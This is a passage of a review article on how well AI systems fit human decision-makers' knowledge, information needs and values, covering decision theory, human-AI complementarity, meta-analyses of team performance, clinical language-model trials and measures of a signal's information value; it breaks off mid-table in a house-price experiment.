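# Aligning AI with a human's knowledge, information needs and values in joint decisions

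## The joint decision and three ways an AI can fit it

In a joint decision, a human and an AI system both contribute information or judgement to one choice, whoever has the final say. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's estimate, or a loan officer may decide the applications that a scoring system leaves open. Alignment here means how well the AI's contribution fits what the person deciding already knows, what she still needs to know, and how she ranks the possible outcomes. Even an accurate AI can fit her badly if its output repeats what she has already worked out, omits a fact that would have changed her choice, or rests on a different view of which mistakes are worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that human-AI teams on average do no better than the better partner alone, and poor fit is one possible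 explanation.

The subject has several roots. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl treated clinicians and statistical formulas as rivals, comparing their predictions, and in nearly all the studies he reviewed the formulas did as well or better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea of partnership to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work. Research on conversation added common ground, the knowledge that two people share and know that they share, which lets each leave out what the other already knows. Researchers on teamwork later asked what machines would need to take part in joint activity as people do.

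Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, bring much of this together in a "complementarity framework" built around three functions of any group that thinks together: reasoning, memory (including knowledge of who knows what) and attention. They add a layer of governance, which settles roles and decision rights. For each function, they compare the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI systems. On goals, for instance, software can track a stated objective without tiring but may drift towards a proxy for it, while people can say what they currently want but may have hidden agendas. The framework synthesises existing work and presents no new data, and they caution that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. The framework helps to locate where a team might go wrong, but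 measuring how far wrong requires a more exact description of the decision.

### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, take that description from statistical decision theory and illustrate it with a traveller who is thinking of booking a flight. Something is unknown at the time of the choice, here whether the flight will be late; this is the state. The traveller has signals that bear on it: the route, the carrier, recent delays, and a prediction from an AI model. She has a set of actions, to book or not to book. A payoff function gives a score to every pairing of action and state, with the heaviest penalty for booking a flight that turns out late. An ideal decision-maker uses the signals $v$ to update her probability for each state $\theta$, then picks the action with the highest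 expected payoff:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid v)\, S(a,\theta)$$

The standard is relative to the information she had. Carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry is still a good decision if the forecast and how bad it would be to get soaked justified carrying it.

Two people can accept the same forecast, reason without error and still do opposite things because their payoff functions differ. In a small example from *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an action that matches the weather loses nothing, one kind of mismatch loses 100 points and the opposite kind loses 50. Suppose the 100-point loss comes from leaving the umbrella at home when it rains. If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving it loses $100p$ points on average and carrying it loses $50(1-p)$, so carrying it is better once $p$ passes one third. If the two losses were equal, the switch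 would come at one half. At a 40% chance of rain, someone with the first payoffs would therefore carry the umbrella, and someone with equal losses would leave it at home.

An AI often contributes a probability of this kind, which is usually tested for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out true. A calibrated forecast lets each person apply her own threshold. But calibration is a weak guarantee, because a program that gave every patient in a hospital the hospital's average infection rate would be calibrated without helping to identify the infected patients.

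Researchers often don't fully specify the decision problem. Hullman and her co-authors examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best response. If researchers don't tell participants how heavily errors are penalized, a choice that looks biased may be sensible for the problem participants thought they were solving.

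Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more fundamentally that the whole framework presupposes a "small world", in which someone can list the states, actions and goals in advance. They argue that many decisions people now bring to AI systems are not like that, and that people may form their preferences only while deciding. This seems right for choosing a career, but much less of a concern for dealing with a late flight. Measures based on the payoff function are well founded when someone can specify the payoffs.

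### Who does what

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and the human decides. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) keep to this arrangement in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where the advice consists of predictions, explanations or both. An AI can also advise without making a prediction. In the model in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), an algorithm points out the features of a case that matter, and the person draws the conclusion, for which she can also use what only she knows.

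Alternatively, the partners divide the cases. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of loan approvals, where software scores the applications and human officers decide the borderline ones. The drawback, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, is that "learning to defer" methods pass a case to the human without sharing any of the system's own information about it, so that information is wasted.

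The human and the AI can also deliberate. *Rationalize* (2026) includes a pairing in which an AI advocate presents evidence, trade-offs and alternatives for a human judge to assess. Disagreements in this pairing are often about whose interests matter and which risks are acceptable, rather than about the facts. A bare recommendation doesn't show whether a disagreement is about facts or values, since a "no" may reflect a low probability or a heavy weight on one kind of error.

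### Augmentation and complementarity

A human assisted by an AI can make better decisions than the human alone but still do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues call it augmentation when AI assistance improves the human's decisions and impairment when it makes them worse. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is harder to reach because the assisted human has to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone.

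Suppose a doctor must judge whether each of many patients has a disease. In half the cases she is sure, and she is right 90% of the time. In the other half she is guessing, and she is right 50% of the time. An AI is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case, and its errors are independent of hers.

| Who decides | Her sure cases | Her unsure cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| She alone | 90% | 50% | 70% |
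| The AI alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best team: her answer when sure, the AI's otherwise | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| She keeps her guess in half of the unsure disagreements | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

When she is guessing, she and the AI disagree half the time, and the AI is right in four out of five of those disagreements. In the last row, she keeps her guess in half of them, so accuracy in the unsure cases drops from 80% to 65%, and the team's overall accuracy drops to 77.5%. This is augmentation, because she gains 7.5 points, but not complementarity, because the hospital would have done better to use the AI's answer every time. The team stays more accurate than the AI alone as long as she keeps her guess in fewer than a third of these disagreements.

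Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) name the two yardsticks in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The rational baseline is the payoff from always following whichever partner is better overall, here 80%. The rational benchmark is the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get from the same information, here 85%. Teamwork can therefore add at most five percentage points.

Those five points depend on her knowing when she is sure. A different doctor might also be right 70% of the time but be equally confident in every case. Whenever she and the AI disagree, the AI is more likely to be right, so the best policy is always to follow it, which limits accuracy to 80%. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish between a lack of potential for complementarity, as with the second doctor, and a failure to use it, as with the first. The two doctors have the same average accuracy, but a remedy for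 one would not help the other. The first would benefit from better habits of reliance, whereas the second needs an AI that is strong where she is weak, or some way of telling her good answers from her bad ones.

### Knowledge, information needs and values

A person's knowledge state is what she believes about the case and the AI before she sees its output, and how confident she is. An AI is aligned with that state when its contribution takes account of her beliefs and adds to them. In the running example, the AI has to help in the cases where she is guessing, because being right only where she is already sure would not help her.

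One real example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), researchers there found signs that the model drew on whether patients had already received diagnostic tests or treatments, by which point their clinicians suspected sepsis. The researchers measured the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The result was 0.62 when they included some predictions made after clinicians had recognised the condition, and 0.47 when they excluded those predictions. Even 0.62 is poor, so the example is imperfect. A clearer hypothetical example is a model that is right about every patient but makes its predictions an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

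Such tools don't have to fail this way. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a model used at hundreds of American hospitals. They scored it against the onset of sepsis and then, more strictly, against the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. On the same scale, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems against onset and 0.80 to 0.90 against the first order. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. An order is only a proxy for suspicion, and a doctor may suspect sepsis well before she orders anything, so these figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is.

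An information need is a piece of information that could change which action is best for the human, given what she already knows. An AI is aligned with her information needs when it supplies such information while she can still act on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a study in which two people and a program worked as a team to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could communicate with its human teammates in a restricted form of natural language. But it did not anticipate what they would need, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. Over time the people conformed to the program's behaviour, and coordination broke down across the team. A test of accuracy would have missed the problem, because the program's information was late but, as far as the account shows, not false.

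Values here are the decision-maker's ranking of outcomes, including how much worse one kind of error is than another. Formally, they are her payoff function. An AI is aligned with them when it recommends the best option under her payoffs rather than its designer's. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. The story could equally be about missing information. To isolate the values, suppose the map plainly shows the tree cover and she knows where each path runs. The tool still ranks paths by distance, but she would rather walk further and stay dry. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that clinicians differ in how far they tolerate false alarms as against missed cases, so one alarm threshold cannot suit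 them all.

The three kinds of fit are distinct but depend on each other. Whether a fact counts as an information need depends on both what she knows and her payoffs. With the umbrella payoffs above, news that raises the chance of rain from 40% to 60% doesn't change her decision, because she was already carrying the umbrella, but someone for whom both mistakes are equally bad would start carrying one. Theorists often hold one kind of fit fixed to study another. In the feature-highlighting model, for example, the designer and the decision-maker always want the same thing, so the only question is what to show her.

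### Agreement, trust and preference training

None of this requires the AI to agree with its user. An AI that copied the doctor's answers would leave the team at her 70%, and the useful AI in the example contradicts her in half of the cases where she is guessing. Aligning the AI with her values means that its recommendations defer to her on how much each outcome matters. If it also deferred to her on whether the disease is present, it would no longer provide the independent evidence that made it useful to consult.

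Trust is also different from fit, because it concerns the human's attitude to the AI. Researchers call trust calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, and Benk and Sokol observe that they typically measure trust by how far people follow the system's recommendations. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the length of the path, but that did not help her. A correct overall opinion of the AI does not guarantee a good team either. If a doctor knows that she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and therefore always follows the AI, she ends up at 80% and ignores her own judgement even where it is better. Trust is still one part of the fit, because the human's beliefs about the AI are part of her knowledge state.

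AI researchers also use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making systems behave in accordance with human goals and values in general. Steyvers and Kumar mention this broader problem, and the difficulty of writing down a utility function that reflects human values, before they turn to the narrower problem of helping a person decide. A common approach to the broader problem is to have people judge a model's outputs and train the model towards the kind they prefer. This shapes the model's general behaviour in advance, based on the preferences of whoever supplied the judgements, but it does not establish whether this doctor has already noticed the fever, or how many false alarms she would accept to catch one more case. A model can also fit a decision-maker without such training. The sepsis model that gave clinicians hours of warning, for example, is a set of decision trees fitted to patient data.

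## How human-AI teams have performed against the better partner alone

To find out whether a team achieves complementarity, researchers have to measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that did this in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched databases covering computer science, information systems and other fields for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found 5,126 papers. They kept those that reported an original experiment in English, scored all three arrangements quantitatively, and gave enough detail to work out how much participants' scores varied. This left 74 papers with 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons.

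Because some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{team average} - \text{baseline average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The baseline was whichever partner had the higher average score when working alone. On average, the teams did worse than this better partner, with a pooled effect size (g) of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. The teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points on the same scale. That gain may be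 somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

Teams can lose to the better partner without losing to the AI, but the two results are easily confused. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release about the paper, teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". In the paper, however, the teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. Teams can outscore both the human and the AI on average and still lose to the better partner, because the better partner changes from task to task. Suppose the human alone scores 60%, the AI 80% and the team 76% on one task, and the human scores 80%, the AI 60% and the team 78%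 on another. Across the two tasks, each partner averages 70% and the team 77%, but the better partner on each task averages 80%.

### Where teams gained and where they lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then compared groups of experiments to see which features went with gains and losses.

| Type of experiment | Comparisons | Team against better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
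| Creation: producing open-ended content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

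The type of task and whether the human or the AI was stronger both had statistically significant effects on how teams performed against the better partner alone. Researchers have studied explanations and confidence displays much more, but neither had a statistically significant effect.

The paper suggests that creative work suits teams because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as boilerplate text, that software can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the human and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the human usually made the final choice. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and their average gain could be due to chance. The evidence that teams do better at creation than at decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they outperform the better partner alone at creation.

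Only three experiments assigned the partners separate parts of the task in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on its features to an AI system, which then made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%. In another, a model classified an image itself when it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and passed the other images to people. People alone were 67% accurate, the model alone 75% and the combination 84%. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote unaided. The combination outperformed the better partner alone in the two experiments with decision tasks, but three experiments are too few to show whether dividing the work helps in general.

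The widest gap in the table is between experiments where the human was the stronger partner and those where the AI was. People improved more on their own performance when the AI was stronger, by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with about 0.4 when they were the stronger partner. But a person who started behind the AI had to make up the whole difference before the team could beat the better partner alone, while any improvement was enough for a person who started ahead. In more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision, often as the weaker partner.

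Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong found that human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone on one task and better on another, even though the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, and in some cases also a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%.

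People would score the same 69% on hotel reviews if they followed the AI in a random 78% of cases and used their own judgement in the rest (0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% ≈ 69%). Random switching always gives a score between those of the two partners. To beat the AI's 73%, people would have had to overrule it mainly when it was wrong, which is hard for weak judges. A review is either fake or genuine, so when the two partners disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, they would disagree in about 48% of cases, and the human would be right in only 31% of those. Overruling the AI therefore lowers people's accuracy unless they can pick out the cases where they are more likely than not to be right.

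Random switching can't explain the result for birds, because 90% is higher than either partner's score. People must have had some ability to tell whose answer was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but judging reviews and judging birds differ in more than people's skill.

### What an average loss does and does not imply

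Although teams did worse than the better partner on average, many did better. The results varied widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 in the true effects, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat the better partner in 140, or 44%.

The benchmark is also stricter than the choice an organisation faces. A hospital has to choose an arrangement before it sees the results, while the better partner in each experiment is identified afterwards. In the two-task example above, always using the AI would give 70%, and so would always using people. The team's 77% would be the best result available to anyone who didn't know which partner suited which task. This matters less when it is easy to find out which partner is better. If an AI is going to read thousands of similar scans, a short trial will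 show whether it outperforms the radiologists, and the benchmark is then fair. For a new or rare kind of case, there may be no past results to compare.

Picking the winner afterwards also biases the comparison. Suppose both partners are truly right 75% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Sometimes the human will come out ahead by luck and sometimes the AI. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of the two scores will average

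$$75 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 76.7$$

A team whose true accuracy was also 75% would then appear 1.7 points worse. The paper describes no correction for this, and none of the referees whose reports appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised it.

The bias probably accounts for only part of the loss, because it shrinks quickly when one partner is clearly better. With the same standard errors, it is about a quarter of a point when the true gap is 5 points, and practically zero when the gap is as wide as the 18 points in the fake-review task. Even for two equally good partners, with 30 people in each condition and an AI score as noisy as theirs, the bias would be about 0.10 in Hedges' g, compared with an estimated loss of 0.23.

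Laboratory tasks may also leave people with little to contribute. In the hotel-review and bird tasks, the person and the AI judged the same item, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions. Vaccaro and colleagues did not record whether participants had any information that the AI lacked, so their data can't show how much of the loss occurred because participants had no such information.

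Decision-makers may also care about something other than average performance. One of Nature Human Behaviour's referees objected that people stay involved in decisions such as bail and radiology because of rare but damaging errors, which an average score does not capture. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI alone makes 80 errors, 10 of them serious, while a team makes 100 errors, 2 of them serious. If a serious error is 20 times as bad as a minor one, the AI's errors do 270 units of harm and the team's do 138, so the team is the better choice even though it is less accurate. According to the journal, the researchers agreed in their reply that the point was important, and their final paper recommends measures that account for how serious different errors are. It is not known whether the teams in these experiments made fewer serious errors.

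The results also changed with publication year. The average effect was −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) for 2022 and 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) for the first half of 2023. The studies from 2022 and 2023 therefore show no overall effect, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate loss or gain. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress and suggest that researchers may have started to design their studies with complementarity in mind.

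### Feedback and learning

In many of the experiments, people had little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed all 74 papers to see whether this mattered. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants received feedback on outcomes, and these conditions supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

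With feedback, the average effect relative to the better partner alone was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), and without it −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00). The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with an effect of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never see the outcome can't learn which explanations to distrust.

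The evidence for this is thin. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so teams in the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Only 24 comparisons, from four papers, combined feedback with explanations. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time, which is mildly reassuring.

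People can also learn to rely on an AI without achieving complementarity. In three datasets that recorded the order of the cases, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from. Agreeing with the AI more often can bring a team up to the AI's level. To exceed that level, people must learn which cases to decide themselves, as the doctor in the earlier example could do by noticing when she was guessing. This may be harder to learn outside the laboratory, where people often find out the right answer late or never.

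### Teams with language models

The apparent progress of 2022 and 2023 has not carried over to newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the results and update the analysis as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Teams outperformed humans alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall was 0.20.

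Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so the comparison with the better partner rests on those. The baseline is again whichever partner scored higher, with no correction for the bias this introduces. The automated method could also add errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. Still, only large, systematic errors could make a real gain look like a shortfall of this size.

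As in 2024, people gained more from AI when it was the stronger partner, and the AI's advantage over people was concentrated in decision tasks. Teams also performed better relative to the better partner when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which the 2024 data had only suggested. Explanations, which had made no difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over humans alone. *AutoAnalysis* presents these patterns as exploratory because studies that differ in one feature often differ in others.

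*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model as well as their usual resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

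*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a more structured way of working with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians using traditional resources were 75% accurate. With the model, they reached 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if it gave its opinion after theirs. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the teams and the model was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real gap of five points. The gain over unaided clinicians was much larger than in the 2024 trial. The structured process may be one reason, but the trials also differed in scoring and in the tool tested.

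Neither trial found complementarity, and reviews of medical studies suggest that this is typical. In a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies, Liu and colleagues found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity (abstract reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*). In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that compared clinicians, language models and the two together. They found that the combination did not always beat the model alone, but they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

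Other studies show that language models help clinicians, but not whether the team does better than the model alone. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) over physicians working without a model. The gain can be much larger for beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. A gain of that size is valuable if the student has to make the diagnosis anyway, but the model might still have done better alone.

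Results are better when a formula combines the two partners' answers. In a 2025 study summarised in UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues statistically combined physicians' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of language models. The combined groups were the most accurate. Berger and colleagues regard complementarity as well documented when independent human and AI judgements are combined this way. Physicians and models must therefore have some complementary strengths, at least on such cases, and part of the shortfall in other studies probably arises when a person has to weigh the AI's answer against her own. Physicians' input can also improve the models' own answers. According to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues found that it improved language models' diagnoses of complex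 cases.

### How a stronger AI raises the bar

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. They seemed to have succeeded by cross-examining the model. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This simple rule was enough to outperform weaker AI systems, but it works only when people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

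The same thing happens to the doctor from the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time when she is sure and otherwise guesses. Suppose the AI improves but she keeps her old habits, including sticking to her guess half the time when she is unsure and the AI disagrees.

| AI alone | Best possible team | Team with her old habits | Gain over her alone | Shortfall against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
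| 80% | 85% | 77.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 88% | 89% | 79.5% | 9.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 95% | 81.3% | 11.3 points | 13.8 points |

Each time the AI improves, the team becomes more accurate but falls further behind the AI alone. The most that ideal teamwork could add falls from five points to one, and then to zero when the AI is right 95% of the time, because it is then more accurate than she is even when she is sure. The average loss against the better partner can therefore grow while people gain more from using the AI, so a growing loss does not show that they have become worse at using it.

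Some commentators conclude from this, Medical Economics reports, that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, bringing a physician back in tends to make outcomes worse. This is true of the doctor in the last row, whose patients would do better if she always followed the AI. But the trials in which models beat physicians used written cases, for which someone had already gathered the facts. A score of 90% on such cases doesn't show how well a model would do when the information it needs hasn't yet been gathered from the patient, or when the physician has noticed something that isn't in the record. A physician who has information the AI lacks can still improve on its decisions, even if its average is far higher than hers.

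## What each partner's information is worth

How much a person and an AI can improve on each other's decisions depends on what each knows that the other doesn't. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the value of a piece of information by calculating the payoff it would give an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs and how outcomes relate to each signal.

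### The value of a signal

With no signal, the ideal decision-maker can't tell one case from another, so the best available payoff, $R(\varnothing)$, comes from taking the same action every time. With a signal $V$, the action can vary with what the signal shows. $R(V)$ is the expected payoff of the best action $a$ for each value $v$, averaged over all the values the signal can take (as before, $\theta$ is the state and $S$ the payoff function):

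$$R(V) = \sum_v P(v)\,\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid v)\,S(a,\theta)$$

The information value of the signal is $R(V) - R(\varnothing)$. It can't be negative because a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, as Amin and colleagues note of a similar measure. If an AI's advice makes a real person's decisions worse, the cause is how she uses it.

Often the question is what a signal would add to a judgement that someone has already made. Guo and colleagues answer it by treating her decisions, $D$, as a signal too, on the reasoning that any information she has used will leave a trace in them. The added value of $V$ is then

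$$R(D \text{ and } V) - R(D)$$

If this is close to zero, either the signal has little to do with the outcome or her decisions already reflect what it contains. $R(D)$ is the score an ideal decision-maker could get from her decisions, which can be higher than her own score. For example, a doctor who was wrong about every patient would score zero, but an ideal decision-maker who knew this could reverse all her answers and be right every time.

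The doctor in the running example is sure in half of her cases and guesses in the rest. To apply the formulas to her, we assume that half of the patients have the disease, that she and the AI are each as accurate with sick patients as with healthy ones, and that the payoff is the share of correct answers.

| What the ideal decision-maker sees | Payoff | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
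| Her yes or no | 70% | 20 points |
| Her yes or no, and whether she is sure | 70% | 20 points |
| The AI's answer | 80% | 30 points |
| The AI's answer and her yes or no | 80% | 30 points |
| The AI's answer, her yes or no, and whether she is sure | 85% | 35 points |

When her confidence is known, adding the AI's answer to her judgement raises accuracy by 15 points, from 70% to 85%, and adding her judgement to the AI's answer raises it by 5 points, from 80% to 85%. Her yes or no alone adds nothing to the AI's answer. She and the AI disagree about 38 patients in every 100, and the AI is right about 24 of them, so an ideal decision-maker who can't tell her confident answers from her guesses will always follow the AI. She is sure in 13 of these disagreements and guessing in the other 25. She is right about 9 of the 13, so a decision-maker who knows her confidence can side with her in those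 cases, gaining nine correct answers and losing four.

Her errors are independent of the AI's in every row of the table, which shows that independent errors don't guarantee complementarity. Independence means her answer provides new evidence about the patient, but evidence is valuable only if it can change a decision. When her bare answer is yes and the AI's is no, the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick, so the best answer remains no.

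With other payoffs, the same bare answer can be worth something. Suppose missing the disease loses 100 points and treating a healthy patient loses 50, the same losses as in the umbrella example. In every 100 patients, there are 19 for whom the AI's answer is no and hers is yes, and 7 of them have the disease. Leaving all 19 untreated loses 700 points, while treating them all loses 600. Her bare yes is now enough to change the decision, which saves an average of one point per patient across all 100.

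A signal's value also depends on which other signals are available. Guo and colleagues give an extreme example, equivalent to tossing two coins and asking whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. A researcher who tested the signals one at a time would conclude that neither was worth collecting. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a Shapley value for each signal, which is the average of what it adds to every possible combination of the others. Similarly, Amin and colleagues point out that better results on a standard benchmark are evidence that an AI's signal is worth more alone, but a person who uses the AI cares about the joint value of its signal and her own.

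### Estimating the value from data

To estimate what a signal adds, researchers need records of past cases that include the signal, the person's decision and the true outcome. They fit two statistical models to these records, one that predicts the outcome from the person's decision alone and one that also uses the signal. For each case, they find the action with the best expected payoff under each model's probabilities and score both actions against the true outcome. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

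The estimate depends on the quality of the models. A flexible model can memorise the cases used to fit it, so the researchers have to test it on other cases. Its probabilities also need to be well calibrated. Guo and colleagues prove that, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, the value lost through poor calibration is at most twice the model's average calibration error. This bound is loose in their X-ray data. The best-calibrated of three methods had an average error of 0.026, so it could have missed up to 0.052, about half of its estimate of 0.108. The other two methods gave estimates of 0.086 and 0.076.

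An average over all cases also doesn't show where the signal helps. The instance-level version of the measure gives the value of a single reading, such as this prediction for this patient, over the cases in which it occurs. If the AI in the running example gave probabilities, a 95% probability of disease would raise the ideal decision-maker's accuracy in such cases from 70% to 95%, because it outweighs even a confident "no" from the doctor. A 55% probability would determine the decision only when the doctor was guessing, and would raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

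Guo and colleagues use the instance-level value to build a new kind of explanation. SHAP, a standard method, divides a prediction among the features behind it. It might show, for example, that a house's age lowered its predicted price by $7,500. Their variant, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides up the value that the prediction adds to human judgement, so it can show which features the AI uses to contribute something people had not already taken into account.

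### An experiment with house prices

To test these measures, Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the United States to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house. Four were easy to interpret, such as living area and year of construction. The other two were the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers labelled these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values to make them hard to use.

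About half of the participants worked with an AI that used all six features, and the rest with one that used only the four clear ones. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to lower its accuracy to the second's level. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5% of the sale price, but the first had more to add to human judgement. The researchers estimated that its predictions could reduce an ideal user's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second. Within each group, some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw a SHAP explanation, and some saw a SHAP explanation with features highlighted according to ILIV-SHAP.

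| Reduction in error after seeing the AI's prediction (percentage points, 95% interval) | AI with more to add | AI with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
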